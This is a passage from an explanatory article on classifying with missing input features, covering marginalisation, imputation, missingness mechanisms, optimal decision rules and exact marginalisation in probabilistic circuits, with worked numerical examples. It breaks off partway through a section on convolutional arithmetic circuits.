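# Classifying with missing input features: marginalisation, imputation and the loss of accuracy

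## Missing inputs and two ways to classify without them

A classifier takes a fixed set of measurements about a case, called features, and returns a class, usually with a probability. In classification with missing features, some of those measurements are absent. Marlin (2008) gives everyday causes in *Missing Data Problems in Machine Learning*: a damaged sensor stops transmitting, a scratch spoils part of a gene microarray, or a doctor does not order every test that might apply.

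Suppose a hospital has a classifier that estimates the probability that a patient has a bacterial infection from age, temperature and a blood marker that is either high or low. A 60-year-old arrives with a fever, and nobody orders the blood test. The hospital has records of 100 earlier patients with the same age and temperature. The marker was high in 30 of them, of whom 27 had an infection, and low in the other 70, of whom 14 had one. The classifier should therefore output 90% when the marker is high and 20% when it is low. The problem is what it should output for the new patient, whose marker is unknown.

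Of the 100 patients in the records, 41 had an infection, regardless of marker value, so 41% is a reasonable output. Getting a trained classifier to produce that number is harder than it looks, and the difficulty depends on what the classifier models.

### Joint models and discriminative classifiers

A joint model gives the probability of every combination of features and class. The table of 100 patients is a very small example. To predict infection without the marker, the hospital adds the infected patients with a high marker to those with a low one and divides by the total. This is marginalisation, which means summing a joint distribution over every possible value of the missing features, or integrating it if those features are continuous.

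A discriminative classifier models only the probability of the class given the complete input. Most neural network classifiers are discriminative. They can distinguish a high-marker patient from a low-marker one, but they do not estimate how common high markers are.

Such a network also cannot run with an entry absent. Each unit in its first layer computes a weighted sum of the features, such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b. If x₃ has no value, this sum is undefined for every unit that takes x₃ as an input. Omitting the term w₃x₃ is the same as setting x₃ to zero, which may mean a black pixel in an image and is an absurd value for a body temperature in Celsius. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019) point out in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* that many learning algorithms, especially those that follow gradients, need numerical inputs and so cannot handle an entry that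 is either a number or "NA". Decision trees are an exception, since they can treat "NA" as one more branch.

Marginalisation takes little computation in some joint models. Marlin's example is linear discriminant analysis, which describes the features of each class by a Gaussian distribution. When features are missing, one deletes their entries from the mean and their rows and columns from the covariance matrix, then classifies as usual. This requires an explicit assumption about how the features are distributed, which a discriminative classifier does not need. In less convenient models, the sum can have an enormous number of terms, since thirty missing yes-or-no features have more than a billion possible combinations. Probabilistic circuits, which are networks of sums and products built under certain structural rules, compute such sums exactly in one pass.

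The same calculation has a second form. Write *o* for the observed values, *u* for a possible set of values of the missing features and *y* for the class. Then

P(y | o) = Σ P(y | o, u) × P(u | o), summed over every u.

For the feverish patient this is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41. The right-hand side is the expected prediction, which averages the classifier's outputs over the possible completions, weighted by the probability of each. A discriminative classifier can marginalise too, but it supplies only the first factor, so another model must supply the second. Under certain assumptions about why the values are missing, no predictor can do better. However, P(u | o) is hard to estimate. According to *Integrated Imputation-Classification for Supervised Learning with Missing Data* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), early methods relied on simple densities such as mixtures of Gaussians, which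 confined them to low-dimensional or simple data.

### Filling the gaps

Imputation replaces each missing feature with a substitute value and passes the completed vector to the classifier as if every value had been measured. The classifier does not change, so existing software still works, which explains much of the method's popularity.

The crudest substitute for a missing value is a constant, usually zero. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2007), in *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models*, prefer an arbitrary value that never occurs naturally when missingness depends on the class both in training and in use. Mean imputation fills in the feature's average over the training cases that have it, or its most common value if the feature is categorical.

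Filling in the most common marker value, "low", for the feverish patient makes the classifier output 20%, less than half the right figure. The size of the error from a substitute value depends on the classifier. If the hospital instead codes low as 0 and high as 1 and fills in the mean, 0.3, a logistic regression fitted to the records outputs 42%, which is nearly right. A decision tree that splits the marker at 0.5 sends the same patient down the "low" branch and outputs 20% again.

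Filling in a constant or a mean ignores everything else known about the patient. Nearest-neighbour imputation finds the training cases most similar on the observed features and fills in the average of their values for the missing feature. Iterative regression starts from a crude fill, predicts each incomplete feature from all the others, replaces the fill with the predictions, and repeats these steps several times. The best-known versions are MICE (multivariate imputation by chained equations), which lets the user pick a regression model for each feature, and missForest, which uses random forests, large collections of decision trees. Because both fit one model per feature, Josse and colleagues reckon that their running time grows at least with the square of the number of features, making them too slow for large data sets.

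All of these are single imputation, which treats a guessed value as if it had been measured. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for each gap, analyses each completed version separately and combines the results. Statisticians devised it for estimating parameters, but it can also be used for prediction, by running the classifier on every completion and averaging the outputs. If the draws come from the right distribution, about three in ten will give the patient a high marker, and the average returns to 41%. Multiple imputation then approximates the expected prediction by sampling. The decision-tree program C4.5 does something similar without random draws. When it reaches a split on a missing feature, it sends a weighted fraction of the case down each branch and adds up the class probabilities at the ends. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost call this distribution-based imputation, but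 it belongs with marginalisation, because the two families differ in whether the classifier acts on one completion or averages over many.

The means or regressions used to fill a new patient's missing values have to come from the training data, since a single patient offers nothing to average. Josse and colleagues found that many implementations of MICE and missForest could complete a table but had no way to apply the fitted model to a later case, though the software library scikit-learn did provide one. Statisticians also recommend including the class when imputing training data, because it carries information about the features, but a new patient's class is unknown.

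### Masks and mechanisms

The mask of a case records which features are observed and which are missing. Josse and colleagues give the vector (1.1, 2.3, −3.1, 8, 5.27) with the mask (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), where 1 marks a missing entry. The classifier receives (1.1, NA, −3.1, 8, NA), so two of the five features are missing, a rate of 40%. (Other papers, including Liu and colleagues', use 1 for an observed entry, which often causes confusion.) With *d* features there are 2^d possible masks, or 1,024 for ten features, which makes it hard to train a separate classifier for every mask as an alternative to marginalisation and imputation.

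Statisticians sort the causes of gaps into three mechanisms, according to what the probability of a mask depends on. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook section by the statistician Stef van Buuren, illustrates them with a weighing scale:

- Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the probability of a gap has nothing to do with the data. The scale's battery runs out.
- They are missing at random (MAR) if it depends only on observed values. The scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and the record shows the surface.
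- They are missing not at random (MNAR) if it depends on the unseen values even after allowing for the observed ones. The scale fails more often under heavy objects.

Gaps are MCAR when an experimenter deletes features at random, but gaps in hospital data rarely are. The 41% above assumes that patients without a blood test resemble those with one. If doctors skip the test for patients who look well, and nobody records how they looked, 41% is too high. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) describes the reverse case, using a model that predicts severe brain injury from the use of blood-thinning drugs. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to say what she takes, so a missing answer is evidence of an injury.

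MAR is the most confusing of the three terms. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) found that authors had used it inconsistently and not always clearly. Marlin shows that MAR imposes odd conditions when any feature can be missing. With two features, the probability that only the first is missing may depend on the value of the second, but the probability that both are missing must not depend on either value, a pattern that few real processes follow.

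### Early work

The vocabulary for missing data comes from Donald Rubin. In *Missing at Random*, Rubin (1973) observed that most articles on missing values assumed randomness and ignored what had caused the gaps. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when ignoring the cause is legitimate, and textbooks trace the three-way classification of missing data to that paper. It dealt with estimating parameters from incomplete data, not with classifying new cases. Ahmad and Tresp (1992) addressed classification in *Some Solutions to the Missing Feature Problem in Vision* and argued against substituting a single value for a missing feature. In their example, six classes lie on a plane and only the vertical coordinate of a new point is known. A horizontal line at that height crosses classes 1, 2 and 3. If nothing is known about the horizontal coordinate, each of the three should get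 a probability of one third, but filling in the mean puts the point in class 2 and makes the network nearly certain of it. If most real points at that height belong to class 1, that class should get the highest probability, and finding this out requires a model of the inputs. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) considered camera pixels that die after training and spam that omits its telltale words. They trained classifiers to withstand the deletion of whichever few features would hurt performance most.

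Ahmad and Tresp also trained networks to recognise seven hand gestures from ten features, the coordinates of five fingertips. The training data were complete, and features were missing only at test. With every feature present, a standard network scored 93.3% on test data and a network of Gaussian units, which also modelled the density of the inputs, scored 91.4%. With half the features missing, the Gaussian network still ranked the correct gesture in its top two 90% of the time by marginalising over them. The standard network did worse than the Gaussian network when features were missing, even when it averaged over the missing values, because this averaging had to treat all values as equally likely. This is one task with a strong dependence between fingers, but it shows that accuracy on complete inputs is a poor guide to accuracy on partial ones.

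### Where the gaps fall

Rubin's problem and Ahmad and Tresp's are different, but the literature often conflates them. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost complained in 2007 that research had dealt mainly with gaps in training data and had seldom compared treatments for gaps at prediction time. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) describes the classical routine as fitting a model to imputed data and then applying it to complete cases. Some medical models are used that way because their users measure every input before requesting a prediction. For the feverish patient, though, an input is still missing at prediction time, and two situations remain.

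In the first case, the training data are complete and features are missing only when the classifier is in use. Experiments imitate this with test-time deletion, which means training on complete data and then removing features from the test cases. Because the classifier was not trained on filled-in values, it treats a fill of zero or the mean as a real measurement, and the completed vector may be unlike anything in the training data.

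In the second situation, both the training and the test data have gaps, so the classifier can learn what a substitute stands for. If missing markers are always coded as −1, a flexible enough classifier can learn the infection rate among patients coded −1 and output that, without modelling the marker. A substitute that ruins a prediction in the first situation may therefore be harmless in the second. A result from one situation is weak evidence about the other, and a claim such as "mean imputation performs badly" cannot be interpreted without knowing what data the classifier was trained on.

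Some studies train on complete data but tune on data with gaps. Globerson and Roweis trained on complete digits but tuned their settings on a holdout set with the same deletions as the test set, so the tuning used some information about the gaps. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) fits its models on complete series and masks only the validation and deployment data, with the caveat that models trained on masked data may respond differently. When the training and test data both have gaps, the gaps need not match. Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, train classifiers with 10% or 30% of values missing and test them at rates of up to 70%.

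### Reading a plot of accuracy against missing rate

Most experiments report a curve of accuracy against the missing rate. The curve starts at the accuracy on complete inputs. When every input is missing, all cases look identical, so the best a classifier can do is always predict the most common class. Its accuracy then equals that class's share of the data. This baseline is 10% for ten equally common classes, 50% for two, and 95% for a disease that one patient in twenty has. An accuracy of 60% is therefore good with ten equally common classes but useless for the disease, where always predicting "healthy" would do better.

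Accuracy can fall to the floor well before every feature is missing. One of Globerson and Roweis's data sets held 5,000 emails, 40% of them spam, described by 185 terms. By the time they had deleted 50 terms, the most they tried, the error of both their classifiers had settled at 40%, the share of spam. Their accuracy was then 60%, the same as that of a filter that lets every email through. Accuracy can also fall below the floor if the values substituted for missing features push a classifier towards a confident choice of some rare class.

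These papers measure performance differently. Globerson and Roweis plot error, so their curves rise, and they give the number of deleted features instead of the share. Their 150 deleted pixels are 19% of the 784 in a digit. Ahmad and Tresp's 90% counts a classification as correct if the true gesture is among the top two guesses, which would happen 29% of the time by chance with seven equally common gestures. Salvador and colleagues report a recovery ratio, which is accuracy with missing inputs divided by accuracy on complete data. For a classifier that scores 90% on complete inputs, guessing gives a ratio of 0.56 with two balanced classes and 0.11 with ten, so equal ratios on different data sets can represent very different improvements over guessing.

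The shape of the curve depends on the data as well as the method. When features repeat one another, as fingertips and neighbouring pixels do, accuracy can stay almost level even with many of them missing. Accuracy also depends on which features are removed. In their main experiments, Saar-Tsechansky and Provost removed the features in the top two levels of a decision tree, which the classifier relied on most. Removing a few of those can reduce accuracy more than removing a much larger number at random.

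## What the best possible classifier can do with part of its input

No method can recover all the accuracy lost when features are missing, because some of those features carry information that the others don't. Separating this unavoidable loss from the loss caused by a poor method requires knowing the best accuracy any classifier could reach on the same partial inputs.

### The optimal rule

A classifier with gaps in its input receives the observed values, *o*, and the mask, *m*. If it answers "infected" for every patient with a particular *o* and *m*, it will be right for a fraction P(infected | *o*, *m*) of them. Its accuracy on these patients is therefore highest when it names the most probable class given *o* and *m*, and a rule that does this for every combination of *o* and *m* has the highest accuracy possible.

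Bayes' theorem splits that probability into parts:

P(y | o, m) = P(y | o) × P(m | o, y) / P(m | o).

The denominator is the same for every class, so it cannot change which class comes out on top. The optimal rule is therefore to choose the class *y* that maximises

P(y | o) × P(m | o, y).

Sharir, Cohen and colleagues prove this in *Tensorial Mixture Models* (2016) for any distribution of the data and any process that creates gaps, and say the proof is common knowledge. P(y | o) is the probability of the class given the observed values alone. The mask factor, P(m | o, y), is the probability that a case of class *y* with those observed values would have exactly these gaps.

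The mask factor can reverse a decision. For the feverish patient, P(y | o) is 41% for infection and 59% for no infection. Suppose doctors skip the blood test for 30% of infected patients, because they start treating them at once, and for 10% of the others. Multiplying each probability by the matching skip rate gives 0.41 × 0.3 = 0.123 for infection and 0.59 × 0.1 = 0.059 for no infection. Infection is now the better answer, with a probability of 0.123 / (0.123 + 0.059), or 68%.

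Often, though, the mask factor drops out. To see when, expand it over the possible values *u* of the missing features:

P(m | o, y) = Σ P(u | o, y) × P(m | o, u, y), summed over every u.

If the class influences the mask only through the features, then P(m | o, u, y) = P(m | o, u). If the gaps are also MAR, P(m | o, u) is the same for every *u*, so it equals P(m | o) and can be moved outside the sum. The remaining terms, P(u | o, y), sum to 1. The mask factor is therefore P(m | o), which is the same for every class, so the optimal rule is to choose the class with the highest P(y | o).

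This simpler rule contains no term for how values go missing. If the joint model is correct, the rule is optimal without retraining, whether a sensor drops 5% of its readings or 80%, and whether it drops them one at a time or in blocks. Sharir and colleagues contrast this with discriminative methods that learn from examples with missing values, which depend on the gaps at test time resembling those in training.

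The assumption about the class is easy to overlook because MAR does not include it. Training records normally give the class of every case, so the class counts as an observed value, and a mask that depends on it can still be MAR. For example, the records of the hospital that skips 30% and 10% of its tests satisfy MAR, but a new patient's class is unknown, and a missing test is evidence of infection. Catoire and colleagues state that prediction requires the class to be independent of the mask given the observed values. They call this condition "non-informative missingness for the outcome" and prove that MAR does not imply it. When the condition fails, as it also can under MNAR, P(y | o) alone is no longer the best basis for prediction.

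So far, every error has counted as equally bad. In Marlin's more general version, the optimal prediction minimises the expected loss under the class probabilities. If missing an infection is five times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the hospital should treat anyone whose probability of infection exceeds one in six, which includes the patient at 41%. A method that ranks the classes correctly can therefore still lead to bad decisions if its probabilities are wrong.

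### Averaging over the missing values

P(y | o) equals the expected prediction over the missing values u, given the observed values o. This is because P(y | o) = Σ P(y, u | o), where the sum runs over the possible values of u, and each term equals P(y | o, u) × P(u | o).

*What to Expect of Classifiers?* (Khosravi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) defines the expected prediction for any classifier paired with any distribution of the features. This prediction equals P(y | o) when the classifier and the feature distribution come from the same joint distribution. Josse and colleagues proved a corresponding result for a predictor that is optimal on complete inputs. Averaging this predictor over the missing values gives the optimal prediction for every partial input if the mask depends only on features that are always observed and the noise in the outcome is independent of the mask. A classifier trained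 only on complete inputs can therefore be optimal on partial inputs at test time, provided that P(u | o) is available from another source.

Suppose that one binary feature is missing and that, given everything observed, it is 1 with probability 0.6. A classifier trained on complete data puts the probability of disease at 0.55 if the feature is 1 and at 0.10 if it is 0. Filling in the likelier value, 1, gives 0.55, so the prediction is "disease". Marginalising gives

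0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.37,

so the prediction is "healthy". Of 100 such patients, 37 have the disease. Imputation is right about those 37, and marginalisation is right about the other 63.

Imputation fails here because it fills in 1, which gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities, and ignores the possibility of 0, which would give a 90% probability that the patient is healthy. Taking a majority vote over many randomly drawn completions also fails, because 60% of them are classified as "disease". Multiple imputation has to average the probabilities across completions before choosing a class.

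Sharir and colleagues built a more extreme case with two binary features and two classes, 0 and 1. The classifier always sees the first feature, which is useless, and never sees the second. The second feature is 1 in about two thirds of cases, and in those cases class 1 is only slightly more common than class 0. When the second feature is 0, the class is always 0. Imputation always fills in 1, so the classifier always predicts class 1 and is right in 33.3% of cases. Marginalisation always predicts class 0 and is right in 66.7%. The best possible accuracy with both features visible is also 66.7%, so an optimal classifier loses practically no accuracy when the second feature is missing, while imputation halves it.

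### When filling in the mean is exact

For the feverish patient, logistic regression with the mean filled in gave 42%, close to the correct 41%. Khosravi and colleagues consider a linear score, a weighted sum of the features, for which filling in the mean is exactly right. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the average score over all completions equals the score at the average completion. If the features are independent, the observed values carry no information about the missing ones, and the correct fill is the training mean. If the features are dependent, the correct fill is the conditional mean, the average of the missing feature among cases with the same observed values.

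Logistic regression breaks this equality because it passes the score *s* through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−s), which flattens out as it approaches 0 and 1. Suppose the missing feature makes the score either 1 or 5, with equal probability. The corresponding outputs are 73% and 99%, which average to 86%. The average score is 3, for which the sigmoid gives 95%. By Jensen's inequality, if a curve bends downwards, the average of its values lies below its value at the average. The sigmoid bends downwards for positive scores and upwards for negative ones. Mean imputation therefore makes the classifier overconfident when the scores of all completions have the same sign, giving too high a probability if they are positive and too low a probability if they are negative.

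The completions can also fall on both sides of zero. Muller, Scornet and Josse (2025), in *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works*, solved this case for Gaussian features. The probit model resembles logistic regression but uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the sigmoid. To get its optimal output, one computes the score with conditional means filled in, divides it by √(1 + v) and applies the curve. Here *v* is the variance that the missing features contribute to the score, given the observed ones. It is large when many features are missing, or when the missing ones vary widely or have large weights. For logistic regression the divisor is √(1 + πv/8), and the result is within four percentage points of the optimum.

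For a patient whose score is −2 after imputation, with *v* = 9, mean imputation gives a 12% probability of infection, whereas the corrected figure is about 28%. The correction divides the score by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign, so in this Gaussian setting mean imputation with conditional means still picks the more likely class. But the hospital whose treatment threshold is one in six would wrongly send this patient home if it used the 12% figure.

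When the distribution of scores is skewed, applying the sigmoid to the average score can even give the wrong class. If the missing feature makes the score 0.5 in nine cases out of ten and −10 in the tenth, the average output is 56%, but the average score is −0.55, which the sigmoid turns into 37%.

Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, bound the error for smooth predictors in general. With one missing feature, the error from filling in the conditional mean is at most half the predictor's greatest curvature times the feature's conditional variance. The error equals this bound in an example from Josse and colleagues, which predicts a number instead of a class. The outcome is x² plus noise, and *x* is uniform between 0 and 1. When *x* is missing, the best prediction is the average of x², or 1/3, but filling in the mean of *x* gives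 (1/2)², or 1/4, so the error is 1/12. The curvature of x² is 2 and the variance of *x* is 1/12, so the bound is also 1/12.

Imputing a missing feature's mean given the observed features is therefore safe when the predictor is nearly linear over the plausible values, or when the observed features determine the missing one. Josse and colleagues give the extreme case of two identical features. Filling in one from the other causes no error, however curved the predictor is, but filling in its overall mean still causes error. These results all concern a predictor fitted to complete data.

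### Why the classifier alone does not settle the answer

Khosravi and colleagues use a logistic regression on two binary features, x₁ and x₂, to show how much the choice of P(u | o) matters. Its output is 0.70 when both features are 1, 0.74 when only x₁ is 1, 0.20 when only x₂ is 1, and 0.24 when neither is. They then give two naive Bayes models (joint models that treat the features as independent within each class), both of which reproduce all four outputs apart from rounding.

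| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in the positive class | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| P(x₁ = 1) in the positive class | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| P(x₁ = 1) in the negative class | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| P(x₂ = 1) in the positive class | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| P(x₂ = 1) in the negative class | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| **With x₁ missing:** P(positive) if x₂ = 1 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| **With x₁ missing:** P(positive) if x₂ = 0 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

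When x₁ is missing, naive Bayes marginalises by leaving out the factor for x₁. If x₂ is 1, model A gives

0.50 × 0.45 / (0.50 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.47,

and model B gives

0.36 × 0.90 / (0.36 × 0.90 + 0.64 × 0.92) = 0.35.

The difference comes from what each model implies about the missing feature. When x₂ is 1, x₁ is also 1 with probability 54% in model A but only 30% in model B, and x₁ being 1 is strong evidence for the positive class. When x₂ is 0, the models predict different classes.

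No test on complete inputs could show which model is right, because both give the same outputs there. The models differ in how often each combination of features occurs. Both features are 0 in 23% of cases under model A and in 6% under model B, so counting such cases in a sample would show which model is right, even without class labels. Khosravi and colleagues prove that infinitely many naive Bayes models agree with any given logistic regression. Their method, naive conformant learning, picks the one of these that best fits the observed features.

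Marginalisation is only as good as the feature model behind it. In Ahmad and Tresp's gesture experiment, where all training data were complete, one network of Gaussian units marginalised by the same formula as the Gaussian network that did best with missing fingertips. But its centres and widths had been set by gradient descent, which did not force the Gaussians to keep describing where the data lay. This network scored 92% on complete test inputs, slightly more than the other, but did worse when features were missing.

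Missing values in the training data can also distort the feature model. Sharir and colleagues note that, under MAR, maximising the likelihood of the observed values allows unbiased learning from incomplete data, but Marlin shows that this depends on the choice of model. In one of his simulations, the first of two binary features is 1 in 80% of cases. The chance that only this feature is missing is 60% when the second feature is 0 and 10% when it is 1, which satisfies MAR. A model that wrongly treats the two features as independent estimates that the first feature is 1 in 72% of cases, while a full joint model fitted to the same data recovers the correct 80%.

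### How fast accuracy must fall

Even with a perfect model of the features, accuracy falls as more of them go missing. How fast it falls depends on how the information about the class is spread among the features.

A simple example has two equally common classes and 100 binary features, each of which matches the class with probability 0.6, independently of the others given the class. The features are equally informative, so the optimal rule is a majority vote among those observed, with ties broken by a coin toss. Its accuracy with *n* observed features is the probability that more than half of them match the class, plus half the probability of a tie. The accuracy is 98% with all 100 features, 92% with 50, 81% with 20 and 73% with 10.

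Removing the first 50 features lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points, and removing the last 10 lowers it by 23. This is because the expected lead of the correct class in the vote grows in proportion to *n*, while random variation in the vote grows only with √n. The ratio of the two, which determines the accuracy, is therefore proportional to √n. Going from 100 features to 50 reduces this ratio by less than a third, starting from a level at which errors are rare.

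Experiments often delete each feature independently with a fixed probability, so the number that remain varies from case to case. For linear prediction with squared error, *Random features models* (2024) shows that the optimal error under this form of MCAR is an average of the errors with *k* features, weighted by the binomial probability that *k* remain. The same averaging applies to accuracy in the example. At a missing rate of 50%, between 40 and 60 of the 100 features remain in about 96% of cases. Optimal accuracy ranges from 90% to 94% across those cases, so the average stays close to 92%.

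Now suppose that one feature matches the class 98% of the time and the other 99 are noise. Accuracy on complete inputs is again 98%, but on incomplete inputs it is 98% if the informative feature is present and 50% if it is missing. When features are missing at random, average accuracy falls linearly with the fraction missing. Third, suppose that ten of the 100 features are exact copies of the informative one. Accuracy then stays at 98% as long as at least one of the ten is present.

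| Features removed at random, out of 100 | 100 weak features | One decisive feature | Ten copies of the decisive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 50 | 92% | 74% | 98% |
| 80 | 81% | 60% | 93% |
| 90 | 73% | 55% | 82% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every accuracy in the table is the best possible for its task, yet at a missing rate of 80% they range from 60% to 93%. An accuracy of 75% at that rate would be poor for a task with ten copies and impossible for a task with one decisive feature. How steeply accuracy falls therefore shows how well a method handles missing features only if another method has been run on the same data with the same deletions.

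If the mask carries no information about the class, deleting features cannot raise the accuracy of an optimal classifier, because a classifier with more features could ignore the extra ones. So if a classifier's measured accuracy rises by more than chance as features are deleted, it was making poor use of the fuller input.

A poor substitute value can remove all the benefit of the observed features. Suppose each of the 100 weak features from the earlier example is coded as 1 when it points to class 1 and as 0 when it points to class 0, and a classifier built for complete inputs counts all 100 votes. If 50 features are missing and zeros replace them, class 0 gains 50 extra votes. Class 1 can then tie at most, so the classifier almost always predicts class 0 and is right half the time. The best possible accuracy with the 50 observed features is 92%, and the classifier reaches it when the missing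 values are replaced with the mean, 0.5, which favours neither class.

Redundancy also makes the choice of method less important. If one of the ten copies is observed, a regression on the observed features can fill in the other nine without error, so imputation performs as well as marginalisation. Imputation should do almost as well as marginalisation on an image with only a few pixels missing at random, and the two should differ only when the gaps are large enough to leave the missing values uncertain.

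## How some joint models sum out missing features exactly

Marginalisation makes the best use of partial input when the joint model is right, but each missing binary feature doubles the number of terms in the sum. So exact marginalisation is practical only for models whose structure lets a computer add up many terms at once.

### Why the general problem is hard

Khosravi and colleagues prove that no fast method can compute the expected prediction of every classifier unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Suppose the features are independent fair coin flips, and a classifier outputs 1 if they satisfy some logical formula and 0 otherwise. Its expected prediction is the share of inputs that satisfy the formula, so computing it amounts to counting the formula's solutions. This is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are each easy to check.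 It is also NP-hard, because the count shows whether the formula has any solutions, and deciding that is NP-hard.

Simplifying the classifier instead of the distribution doesn't make the expected prediction easy to compute. If the classifier returns the value of one feature, its expected prediction is that feature's marginal probability, which is #P-hard to compute for probabilistic graphical models. These models describe a joint distribution by a graph of direct dependencies between variables.

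Averaging an arbitrary logistic regression over an arbitrary naive Bayes distribution is NP-hard, even though each takes only linear time to evaluate. But the average also takes linear time if the logistic regression is the one that the naive Bayes model implies, as in naive conformant learning. The difficulty therefore depends on how the classifier and the feature distribution are related, and a single joint model supplies both.

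### Two easy cases

Naive Bayes can leave out the factor for a missing feature because all the other factors move outside the sum. If x₂ is missing:

Summing over the values of x₂ gives Σ P(y) × P(x₁ | y) × P(x₂ | y) = P(y) × P(x₁ | y) × Σ P(x₂ | y).

The last sum is 1, because x₂ must take some value. With thirty missing features, the billion-term sum splits into thirty separate sums that all equal 1.

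A Gaussian mixture describes each class by a weighted sum of Gaussians. The integral of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the integrals, so one can integrate out the missing features by deleting their entries from the mean and covariance matrix of every component, as in linear discriminant analysis, and leaving the weights unchanged.

Naive Bayes ignores all dependence between features within a class, and Sharir and colleagues note that classic mixtures scale badly to high-dimensional data such as images. But the two calculations rest on rules that can be applied repeatedly. A sum over missing values can be moved inside a weighted sum, and it can be split across a product whose factors share no features.

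### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit builds a large joint distribution by alternating these two operations. Poon and Domingos (2011), in *Sum-Product Networks*, introduced the best-known kind, building on earlier arithmetic circuits. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, gives the current definitions. A circuit has three types of node:

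- A leaf holds a simple distribution over one feature, or a few, and outputs the probability (or density) of the observed value.
- A product node multiplies its inputs.
- A sum node adds its inputs, using non-negative weights. These can always add up to 1 without any loss of modelling power.

The scope of a node is the set of features that feed into it, directly or through the nodes below. To give exact marginals, a circuit should be smooth and decomposable. It is smooth if all the inputs of each sum node have the same scope, which makes the node a mixture of distributions over the same features. (Poon and Domingos call smoothness "completeness".) It is decomposable if the inputs of each product node have no features in common, so that the node treats separate groups of features as independent.

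When a feature is missing, the sum over its values starts at the top of the circuit. A sum node passes this sum to every input. At a product node, only one input contains the feature, so the sum passes to that input and the others don't change. Repeating these steps moves the sum down to the leaves for the missing feature. The probabilities in each of these leaves add up to 1, so the leaf outputs 1.

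Classifying a case with missing features therefore takes three steps:

1. Set every leaf of a missing feature to 1, and evaluate the other leaves at the observed values.
2. Compute the sums and products once, from the bottom up. The top node for class *y* then gives P(o | y), the probability of the observed values in that class.
3. Multiply each class's result by the prior probability of the class, and divide by the total over all classes.

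The computing time is proportional to the number of connections in the circuit, however many features are missing. The same circuit handles every mask without retraining. If a leaf covers several features with one Gaussian, marginalising removes the missing features' entries from its mean and covariance matrix, as before.

Without decomposability, a product node could multiply two leaves for the same binary feature. Suppose these leaves assign the value 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The product is 0.09 whether the feature is 1 or 0, so the true sum is 0.18, but setting both leaves to 1 gives 1. Without smoothness, a sum node could give weight 0.5 to a leaf for x₁ and 0.5 to a leaf for x₂. Its outputs add up to 2 over the four combinations of the two binary features, but setting both leaves to 1 again gives 1. Decomposability is the more restrictive condition. Peharz calls smoothness "a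 bit of a cosmetic property", since one can repair a circuit that lacks it.

### A circuit worked by hand

Consider two binary features and two equally common classes. In class A the features usually agree, and in class B they usually differ. Each class has one sum node over two product nodes, and each product node has a leaf for x₁ and a leaf for x₂. Writing each product as the pair P(x₁ = 1), P(x₂ = 1), the circuits are:

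- Class A: 0.7 × (0.9, 0.9) + 0.3 × (0.1, 0.1)
- Class B: 0.5 × (0.9, 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.1, 0.9)

| Node | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | x₁ = 1, x₂ missing |
|---|---|---|
| A, first product | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| A, second product | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| A, sum | 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.57 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 |
| B, first product | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
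| B, second product | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| B, sum | 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 |
| **Probability of class A** | 0.57 / 0.66 = **0.86** | 0.66 / 1.16 = **0.57** |

Summing the completions confirms the right-hand column. With x₂ = 0, the sum nodes give 0.09 for class A and 0.41 for class B. Adding these to the values for x₂ = 1 gives 0.66 and 0.50, the same as the single pass.

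The probability of class A falls from 0.86 to 0.57 because the best evidence is whether the two features agree, which can't be determined from one feature alone. The value of x₁ by itself is weak evidence, since x₁ is 1 in 66% of class A and 50% of class B. When x₁ is 1, the more likely value of x₂ is also 1, but its probability is only 57%. Imputing that value would return the probability of class A to 0.86, as if someone had seen the two features agree.

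A naive Bayes model of the same classes would also give 0.57 when x₂ is missing, but only 0.64 when both features are 1, because it can't represent agreement between the features. The circuit can represent it, even though each of its products treats the features as independent. In class A, observing x₁ = 1 raises the weight of the first product from 0.7 to 0.63 / 0.66, or 0.95, which raises the probability that x₂ is 1 from 0.66 to 0.86. Circuits with many layers reuse small mixtures inside larger ones, so a compact circuit can represent a mixture with exponentially many components.

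For real data, someone has to decide which features each product separates. Researchers designed early sum-product networks by hand or learned their structure by repeatedly splitting the training data. They grouped similar cases to create sum nodes and tested for independent features to create product nodes. The three constructions below avoid that search.

### Convolutional arithmetic circuits

Sharir and colleagues borrow their structure from convolutional networks. They cut an image into patches that don't overlap and describe each patch by a mixture of M simple distributions, such as Gaussians. If dᵢ is the mixture component that generated patch xᵢ, the probability of the whole image is

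P(x₁, …, x_N) = Σ P(d₁, …, d_N) × P(x₁ | d₁) × … × P(x_N | d_N), summed over every choice of components.

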